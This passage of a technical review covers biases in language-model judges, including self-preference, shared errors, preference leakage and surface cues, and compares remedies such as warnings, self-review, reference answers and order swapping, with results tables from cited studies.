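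That is reasonable support, but it leaves some doubt. The 79.8% includes pairs that both methods called unequal, so it does not show how often people confirmed the equal pairs, the only ones used in the self-preference score. GPT-5 and Gemini also differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 points that separate "equal" from "unequal".

Random labelling mistakes would not create a score as high as LongCat's. A false self-preference would appear only if GPT-5 and Gemini consistently underrated one model's answers, and an overall match rate cannot rule that out. The scores are best read as measuring how much more a judge favours its own answers than GPT-5 and Gemini do.

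The baseline is also meant to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it doesn't do this reliably. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so a preference that helps one target hurts the other by the same amount. On average, the baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. If a judge always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest answers, it will choose itself every time and have a baseline of 50%. Its self-preference score will be 0.5, even though it chooses only by length.

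The cause may not matter for a leaderboard, because the judge's own answers gain an unfair advantage either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, since hiding the authors' names or styles won't help much if the cause is length.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the judge to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before it decides. The prompt reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had high levels of it. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking for an explanation first was less reliable and sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

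The paper describes the final verdict as a majority vote over the five criteria, but under its printed prompt the judge must output only one letter, based on overall quality. Collecting five separate votes would be a different method, so the 31.5% may not apply to it.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers. If it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will accept "Sydney" from any model and may reject "Canberra". This favours models that make the same mistakes as the judge, which is a different bias from self-preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same provider.

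Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the effect with a similarity score called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its chance agreement is how often the two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.653 of the questions. If both are right on 70% and both are wrong on 10%, CAPA is 0.42 when they always choose the same wrong option (80% agreement) and 0.13 when they always choose different wrong options (70% agreement). The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures near misses.

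Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B was the more accurate of the two, with 51% correct against 41%.

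Accurate models are also more similar to accurate judges, so Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis with accuracy held constant. The correlation remained but was smaller:

| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.60 (7 billion) | 0.42 (72 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65 (8 billion) | 0.45 (70 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.65 (9 billion) | 0.65 (27 billion) |

Larger judges in two of the three families therefore depended less on similarity. But across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A stronger judge may be less swayed by a given degree of similarity, but it is likely to be more similar to the strong models it judges. The study does not establish whether similarity causes the higher marks, since testing this would require making a model less similar without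 changing its ability.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of judge that scores work against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and switching to each vendor's higher-tier model did not remove the correlation. Language-model judges also repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

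Some of those errors may come from the human labels rather than the judges. The possible causes listed in the paper include similar training among the judges, disagreement between human raters and unstated marking conventions, and its data cannot separate them. If the human labels follow a convention that the written criteria omit, every judge will seem to make the same mistake.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared mistakes are also hard to detect without human labels, because judges that consistently make the same mistake don't contradict each other. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, which limits what a panel can achieve.

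### Preferences passed on through training data

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model then judges the new model's answers, it may score them higher because they share its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found this effect when the same model wrote the training answers and acted as judge. They also expect it when these roles go to two different models, if one descends from the other or both belong to the same family.

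In their main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small student models on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. Their leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher judges, relative to its average win rate under both teachers. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

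| The two teachers, also the judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral 7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |
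| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show almost no leakage when paired with each other. But the score compares two judges, so it misses any preference they share. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rate similar kinds of answers highly, each may favour the other's student as much as its own, and both may still be unfair to a third model.

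Leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and it was strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up superficial features such as format. Leakage also affected subjective questions most. There is some evidence of a wider family effect in judges of images and text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), the judge favored the related model in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models.

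All three teachers date from 2024, and the main experiment does not compare weaker judges with stronger ones. Still, a stronger judge would not obviously be less biased, because the bias depends on how the judge and the student are related. Using the strongest judge could even increase the bias, since that model is also a popular source of training data. Developers rarely say which models' outputs they trained on, so a team may not be able to check whether its judge and student are related.

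### Surface cues

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests for twelve biases. Seven concern the style of an answer: its length, formatting, citations, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two involve misleading context: a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a line between the answers ("wait, wait, wait") that makes the second look like a correction of the first. The other three are the position of the answer, cues about the author's gender and cues about the author's race.

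For the style biases, a model rewrote pairs of answers that people had already ranked, adding the cue to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. To separate bias from lack of competence, the benchmark counts only pairs that the judge got right before the change. Its sensitivity rate is the share of those verdicts that become wrong afterwards. The table shows this rate for selected cues and for all twelve together, along with the judge's overall loss of accuracy, which follows from the paper's counts of changed verdicts:

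| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Majority claim | Position | All twelve | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 12.4% | 2.2 points |
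| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 21.5 points |

The four strongest judges are much less sensitive overall than the other two, but each has its own weak spots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not easily swayed by citations, but it is as easily swayed by formatting as Qwen3 8B. All four came out in the first seven months of 2025 and are now old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

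The figures in the last column are much lower than the sensitivity rates because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts became wrong and 291 became right. Many of those 291 changes are probably random or side effects of the rewriting, because a cue that favours the worse answer should not correct a verdict. The benchmark therefore doesn't fully separate bias from other errors, since it excludes pairs that the judge got wrong at the start but keeps pairs that it got right by luck.

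Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the benchmark's rewritten pairs and kept only those where it still preferred the better answer, which may make judges with similar weaknesses look better than they are. The tests of gender and race bias add an opening line such as "I am a woman" to the better answer only. A judge could reasonably mark that answer down because the line is irrelevant, so a changed verdict is not clear evidence of prejudice.

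Two reward models are the clearest example of judges that are about equally accurate but not equally fair. Both have 8 billion parameters and build on Llama 3.1. Their accuracies on the original pairs are 83.1% and 83.0%, but their sensitivity rates are 23.3% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to larger and cleaner training data.

A judge with fewer biases can still make more errors because of them. An automated search by Lai and colleagues found 48 biases in a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the 7-billion version and 19 in the 14-billion version. Those biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by 4.5, 4.7 and 10.1 points respectively. The smallest judge was already close to guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

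### Which biases fall with capability

| Bias | Effect of a stronger judge | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, confident tone and concrete detail | Falls | The four strong judges in JudgeBiasBench are far less sensitive than GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Length | Falls, but unevenly | Large drop from the weakest judges, though o4-mini still has a rate of 30.5% |
| Position, when one answer is correct | Falls | The best recent judges rarely change their verdicts on JudgeBench |
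| Shared mistakes | Does not reliably fall | Larger judges depend less on similarity, but strong models make more similar mistakes |
| Preference for a model trained on the judge's outputs | No evidence that it falls | Depends on how the models are related |
| Self-preference | Evidence conflicts | No clear link with ability among equally good answers, but growth with size in some families on factual questions |
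| Formatting and majority claims | Evidence conflicts | Weak judges do worst, but some strong ones are no better than Qwen3 8B |
| Position, when the choice is a matter of taste | Evidence conflicts | Results change with the prompt, the tie option and how close the answers are |
| Gender and race cues | Evidence conflicts | No steady improvement, and the test may penalise reasonable verdicts |

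## Instructions that make a judge less biased

A team can often reduce bias without replacing its judge, by changing what the prompt asks for. Researchers have tested five main changes. The wordings here are condensed examples:

| Change | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Warning that names the bias | "An answer may cite studies. A citation can be invented and does not make a claim true. Judge the claim." |
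| Reasoning before the verdict | "Work through the problem and check both answers. Put your verdict on the last line." |
| Scoring by criteria | "Compare the answers on accuracy, then completeness, then clarity. Then name the better one." |
| Reference answer | "Here is a correct solution. Choose the answer that reaches the same result." |
| Self-review | "You chose answer B. Did its length influence you? Explain, then decide again." |

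A warning or a self-review draws the judge's attention to a feature that should not count, so it helps most when the judge can already pick the better answer. A reference answer supplies information that the judge may lack. Asking for reasoning or criteria makes the judge check more before it gives a verdict. An explanation that follows the verdict can't change it, because a language model writes its output from start to finish.

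### Reasoning first and scoring by criteria

*VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that mark answers as right or wrong, includes a typical prompt that asks the judge to reason before giving a verdict. The judge analyses a maths problem and a proposed solution, then writes "yes" or "no" on a separate last line. Reasoning first can help the judge find a mistake, but the reasoning can itself be wrong. In the bookshop example, GPT-4 gave its explanation before its verdict and still added the subtotals incorrectly.

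Giving a judge explicit criteria can bring its verdicts much closer to those of experts. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) tests several prompts for DeepSeek-V3 by comparing its verdicts with expert choices between pairs of answers. On summaries, agreement with the experts (kappa) rose from 0.61 to 0.68 when the judge saw a checklist of criteria and gave a single verdict. On written content such as articles, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the judge graded the answers on every criterion before giving its overall verdict.

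These gains may not come from reduced bias. A checklist also tells the judge what the experts care about, which would raise its agreement with them even if it still favoured long or neatly formatted answers. The clearest evidence that criteria reduce a specific bias is the drop in self-preference described in the previous section.

### Warnings and self-review on seven biases

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a warning with a self-review on about 500 items for each of seven biases. Their judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They took the tests for length, position, majority claims and emotional tone from earlier work, and built new ones for citations, confident wording and formatting.

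In the new tests, a model rewrote both answers to each question, adding the misleading cue to the wrong answer and making the right one plainer or more hesitant. For example, one question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites a made-up 2021 paper reporting that phones die.

Each judge worked under four conditions:

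1. With the standard prompt, it named the correct answer without explaining its choice. This prompt already told it to be objective and avoid bias.
2. With the warning, the prompt also named the bias and described how it works.
3. With self-review, the judge model received its earlier verdict and reasoned step by step about whether the named bias had influenced it. It then decided again with that analysis in view.
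4. With the detector, a separate model trained to spot biased verdicts wrote the analysis.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. For position, it shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge made the same choice in both orders.

| Judge and condition | Length | Position | Majority | Tone | Citations | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 94.0 | 87.4 | 95.4 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
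| Warning | 95.2 | 85.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| Self-review | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Detector | 97.8 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, standard | 95.0 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| Warning | 94.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Self-review | 95.8 | 78.2 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Detector | 97.2 | 76.2 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
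| Gemma 4 26B, standard | 76.4 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| Warning | 75.4 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 81.2 | 74.8 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Self-review | 91.6 | 87.8 | 96.2 | 82.5 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| Detector | 89.4 | 60.4 | 92.6 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 91.6 | 88.6 |

Self-review improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The warning improved 13 combinations, left one unchanged and made seven worse.

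On average, the warning gained 3.4 percentage points and self-review gained 4.6. But two thirds of the warning's total gain came from citation bias. Across the other six biases, the warning gained 1.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for self-review.

### Where the warning did not help

The warning lowered accuracy on formatting for all three judges, on length for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma, and on tone for gpt-oss-120b. It also made Claude less consistent when the order changed. Each of these drops was at most 1.8 points, or about nine items, so chance could explain any one of them. Still, the warning clearly did little to improve accuracy on length and formatting, where self-review helped every judge.

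A likely reason is that both tests use maths problems. In the length test, the right answer is a bare number and the wrong one comes with full working. Warning the judge that longer answers are not always better doesn't tell it which answer is right. In self-review, the judge writes out its reasoning, which gives it another chance to solve the problem. On the length test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.4% with a warning but rose to 91.6% with self-review.

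If that explanation is right, part of the benefit of self-review comes from the extra reasoning and has little to do with bias. Yin and colleagues did not test a self-review prompt that didn't mention bias, so we can't separate the two effects using their results.

The position warning describes the bias as a preference for the first answer, so it could make a judge that favours the second answer even more biased.

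### Why a warning worked better for citations

With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes on the citation test, for an accuracy of 78.8%. The warning raised accuracy to 90.6%, and self-review raised it to 84.4%. The warning corrected 62 of the mistakes, while self-review corrected only 28. Self-review didn't make any correct verdicts wrong, but the warning's final score implies that it did so in three cases.

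The difference comes from the question the reviewer has to answer. In self-review, the judge first considers whether its verdict was biased, with instructions to answer "no" unless there is clear evidence. A judge can therefore notice that a claim is false and still answer "no".

In an example from Yin and colleagues, the question asks what link a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield confirmed. The right answer hesitantly denies any link between the MMR vaccine and autism, while the wrong answer cites the paper as having documented such a link. During self-review, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent but kept its wrong verdict. It decided that the verdict rested on relevance, because the wrong answer described what the paper had claimed. With the warning, Claude chose the right answer.

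A warning tells the judge to discount citations before it chooses an answer, so the judge never has to work out why it made a choice. The warning's advantage was 9.2 points for Gemma but only 0.4 for gpt-oss-120b.

The citation warning also fitted the test unusually well, because it told the judge not to penalise answers that sound casual or unsure, and the rewriting had made the right answers sound that way. A team that knows less about how its answers may mislead a judge should expect a smaller gain.

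### Self-review when the bias is unknown

Both remedies above require a team to name the bias in advance, which it often can't do. Yin and colleagues therefore tried two vaguer forms of self-review with Claude Opus 4.6. In one, they asked the model whether any systematic bias had influenced the verdict. In the other, they defined all seven biases without saying which one applied.

| Bias | Standard | Bias named | Any bias | All seven defined |
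|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Position | 87.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| Majority | 95.4 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Tone | 86.4 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Citations | 78.8 | 84.4 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

For position and tone, general self-review is nearly as effective as naming the bias, but the paper is too generous in concluding that this holds overall. The average gain falls from 3.1 points when the prompt names the bias to 1.8 when it mentions only "any" bias, and most of the benefit for length and citations disappears. Defining all seven biases keeps a gain of 2.1 points and, for length and citations, works almost as well as naming the right one. A list is therefore probably the better choice for a team that doesn't know what to look for.

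Self-review could also fail if a judge defends its own verdicts. To test this, the researchers told Claude either that the verdict was its own or that another model had made it. The results differed by at most 0.8 points, so Claude did not seem to defend its own verdicts in this setting.

### A model trained to find biased verdicts

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model to do the reviewing. This is the detector in the comparison above. They built it in four steps:

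1. They gave judges pairs of answers in an original and an altered version. The altered version might shorten the right answer to a bare number, or add a claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong one.
2. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original pair and wrong on the altered one.
3. A reasoning model wrote an analysis of each verdict, and they kept only analyses that reached the correct label.
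4. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 of these analyses.

In use, the detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set limit. The method works with closed models because it does not change the judge itself.

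The researchers tested the detector on eight judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the judges' accuracy rose by an average of 37.2 points on length, 9.9 on majority claims and 8.5 on tone. For position, the share of pairs they judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.2 points.

A plain warning did far less, raising the scores of Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 1.0 point across the same four biases. That agrees with the newer study, where warnings raised scores by an average of 1.5 points on them.

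The detector's full analysis helped more than its verdict alone. On the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it was told only whether the detector had found bias, but to 91.2% when it was given the full analysis. The detector may often have been solving the maths problem for the judge. With the detector's help, Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.2% to 92.0% on the altered pairs. Yet Llama's consistency score implies that it was right on at most 52% of the original pairs, where both answers showed their working. That is close to guessing, so Llama probably needed the solution more than a reminder about length.

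The gains also depended on the test and the size of the detector. On adapted versions of LLMBar and JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter detector improved average accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.1 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version improved it by 4.6 to 11.1 points.

Yin and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter detector on three newer judges and three biases absent from its training. It helped all three judges with citations, but it lowered accuracy on formatting for all of them and on confident wording for two, or five of the nine cases. They attribute this to the unfamiliar biases and expect a retrained detector to do better.

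That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest drops were on position bias, which the detector's training did cover. Consistency fell for all three judges, and Gemma's went from 83.7% to 60.4%. The detector was also trained on the verdicts of older judges, and a model of its size may be too weak to review some newer ones. A team using such a detector should test it on its own judge before relying on it, even for biases the detector was trained on.

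### Reference answers

A judge with a correct reference answer only has to compare answers against it, which is usually much easier than solving the problem itself. This is why a reference can help more than a larger judge.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 1,200 responses to 200 questions, mostly on business and finance. Human graders marked each response as correct or incorrect. Five judges then marked the responses one at a time or picked the correct one from a pair. They did so without a reference, with a reference that the judge had written itself, and with a correct one written or edited by people. The table shows their kappa with the human labels on pairs, split by whether the judge could answer the question itself:

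| Judge | Own answer to the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its kappa as a judge was only 0.30. Giving it a reference it had written itself lowered kappa to 0.16, while a human reference raised it to 0.83. Neither letting the judges reason before each verdict nor taking the majority of five attempts made up for the missing knowledge. A good average can hide this problem if the judge can answer most of the questions.

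In the comparison between a weak and a strong judge, each marked responses one at a time. Qwen2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 when given human references, higher than the much stronger GPT-4o reached with no reference (0.47) or with its own (0.52). Human references also narrowed the gap between the two judges. GPT-4o led by 0.47 to 0.24 when neither had references, and by 0.68 to 0.63 when both had human ones.

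The weaker judge's advantage mostly disappears on pairs. Qwen2.5 7B with human references had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.85, while GPT-4o had 0.82 with no reference and 0.86 with its own. These models are also old. A current judge could probably answer more of the questions itself, so a reference would add less, but the same problem would return on questions too hard for that judge.

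The test may also somewhat overstate how much references help. The human graders saw the same references and were told to mark each response as if the reference were correct, so a judge that follows the reference will agree with them, even in doubtful cases.

References need checking, because a wrong one can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and 15 of them had a wrong or inconsistent reference. One reference gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. In their tests, incorrect references led judges to reject correct responses, but reference answers to unrelated questions did not.

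References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct worked about as well as references written by people. However, a reference from the judge itself can increase self-preference, so another model is a safer source.

References can also help on questions that have no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares 11 open judges with and without them. Average agreement between the judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. The gain was 7.1 points on MT-Bench but only 2.0 on the adversarial part of LLMBar. Some of the added agreement may be shared error, since a wrong reference can mislead every judge in the same way. Using a vote over five references instead of a single reference raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%.

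### When the misleading feature is a real sign of quality

Most tests of warnings and self-review add a known cue to questions with a known answer. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the cue accompanied the wrong answer in every test except the one for position. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would therefore score 100% on the length test, and one that always rejected answers with citations would do about as well on the citation test. These tests don't show whether a judge has learned to ignore a feature or has started to penalise it.

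A strong warning about length or citations could make a judge worse in ordinary use, where a longer answer may be more complete and a citation may be genuine. People also often prefer longer answers. In the MT-Bench votes used in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the longer answer won about 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that penalises length would agree with those voters less often, whether or not the longer answers were better.

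Yang, Bao and colleagues found a clear case of over-correction in a trained model. They trained a second version of their detector on only the "biased" or "not biased" labels, without the analyses. It did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero when they rebuilt the length test so that the longer answer was always right. The version trained on full analyses remained accurate.

None of these studies ran the same check on a plain warning. A team can run it by testing its prompt on pairs where the longer answer is better in half the cases, or where some of the citations are real. If accuracy rises on one kind of pair and falls on the other, the warning has only reversed the bias. The team can also word the warning more carefully. "Length alone does not make an answer better" leaves the judge free to reward useful detail, unlike "prefer short answers".

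### Equivalent wordings can change the verdict

A new prompt can change verdicts even if it asks for the same thing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two small judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, and the prompt with step-by-step instructions generally gave less consistent verdicts. The sample is tiny, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion.

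Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items. Their prompts included different wordings of the same question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated prompts unchanged to measure random error, then subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between two wordings. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave a summary the same coherence score on 99.2% of repeats but only 77.2% of rewordings, a loss of 22 points.

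The average loss was 18.1 points for scoring coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the preferred answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. When the researchers accounted for similarities between models from the same developer, only the first two losses were clearly larger than 2 points, their threshold for practical importance. They checked the structure of the prompts automatically, but nobody independently confirmed that each pair of wordings means the same thing.

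Much of the problem with coherence came from the five-point scale. Reducing the scores to "high" and "low" cut the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A team that scores answers by criteria may therefore get steadier results by asking a yes-or-no question about each criterion than by rating it on a five-point scale.

A stronger judge was not reliably more stable. In the Qwen3 family, the model with 8 billion parameters lost 6.0 points on factual accuracy, the one with 14 billion lost 4.2 and the one with 32 billion lost 4.4. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 points on coherence, about the average, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 6.2.

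Small improvements from a debiasing prompt are therefore hard to interpret. Outside the citation test, the warnings in the study by Yin and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, and the study tested one wording for each bias. A harmless rewording can change a larger share of verdicts than that, although some of the changes will cancel out in the accuracy figure. To find out whether a warning works, a team should compare it with several neutral rewordings of its usual prompt. The evidence for reference answers is more secure against changes in wording, because Krumdick and colleagues repeated their main tests with a second set of prompts and got very similar results.

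## Swapping the order, asking again and using several judges

A team can also keep its prompt and collect more verdicts on each pair of answers. It can show the answers in both orders, ask the same judge again, or ask several different judges.

Swapping the order, asking again and using several judges each deal with a different kind of error. Suppose a judge favours the first answer, also favours the longer one, and sometimes changes its verdict by chance. If the answers are swapped, the judge's preference for the first answer now helps the other one, so some verdicts will change and expose the bias. But a swap does nothing about biases towards length, formatting or any other feature of the answers themselves, because those features are the same in both orders. Asking again in the same order reduces only the random error. A panel reduces the length bias only if some of its members don't share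 it.

### When the two orders give different winners

When swapping the order of two answers changes the judge's verdict, teams usually record a tie. The effect on measured accuracy depends heavily on the labels.

Suppose a judge picks a winner in 100 pairs of answers, and people clearly prefer one answer in each pair. In the first order, the judge gets 80 right. Swapping the answers changes its choice on 20 pairs, 10 of which it initially got right. If the team records those 20 as ties, only 70 verdicts are right, so accuracy seems to drop by ten points. If a tie earns half credit, the score returns to 80. The 80 verdicts that did not change are also more reliable than the original 100, since 70 of them, or 87.5%, are right.

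Now suppose that people called 30 of the 100 pairs ties. A single call gets 56 of the 70 clear pairs right (80%) and all 30 ties wrong, because it has to name a winner. When the order is swapped, the verdict changes on 14 of the clear pairs, including 7 that were right at first, which leaves 49 right. If the verdict also changes on 18 of the 30 human ties, the rule correctly records those 18 as ties, and agreement rises from 56 pairs to 67.

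The same rule on a similar judge therefore looks harmful with one set of labels and helpful with the other. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, give a real example of the first case. They had five judges compare answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever a judge's two verdicts disagreed. But they had left out all the votes that people had called ties, so the 12% to 22% of results they recorded as ties could only lower a judge's agreement with the human votes.

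When swapping the order of the answers flips the judge's verdict, a win rate can count the comparison as half a win for each model. This gives the same result as averaging the win rates from the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position.

### Letting the judge call a tie

The judge can also declare ties itself. In their November 2026 study of summaries, Zarei and colleagues tested whether this makes verdicts more consistent. When each judge had to pick a winner in 1,200 pairs, flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. The researchers then repeated the comparisons with an "equal" option. With this option, a judge can also be inconsistent by naming a winner in one order and answering "equal" in the other.

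| Judge and layout | Flips, forced choice | Flips, "equal" allowed | "Equal" in one order only | Inconsistent with the combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 27.8% |
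| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

The option to answer "equal" reduced flips in seven of the eight settings, but the total share of inconsistent pairs rose in six. That total counts a change from a win to a tie as much as a change from a win to a loss, which is a larger error. If a change to a tie counts half as much, the option helped in four settings and hurt in four, and the difference was less than four points in all but one. In that setting, DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, the model answered "equal" on only one of the 1,200 pairs, yet having the option raised its flip rate by almost 17 points.

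The last column shows a method that combines three changes. The judge first writes an analysis of each summary on its own, without naming a winner. It then compares them separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and it may call a tie on each. Zarei and colleagues report that the analysis and the tie option together cut the judge's inconsistency by 44% to 65%. However, their baseline is judging by criterion without either step, and that baseline was less consistent than a plain forced choice in seven settings. Compared with the plain forced choice, the combined method did better in seven settings and worse in one.

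Much of this consistency comes from ties. Although the prompt told the judges to call ties sparingly, in both orders they answered "equal" in 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the ties were correct.

### Asking the same judge again

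Repeating a question is a poor way to look for position bias. Han and Kim ran their whole procedure, with both orders, three times on 500 of the pairs:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Same result in all three runs | Kappa with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.202 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.217 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.266 |
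| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.052 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.302 |

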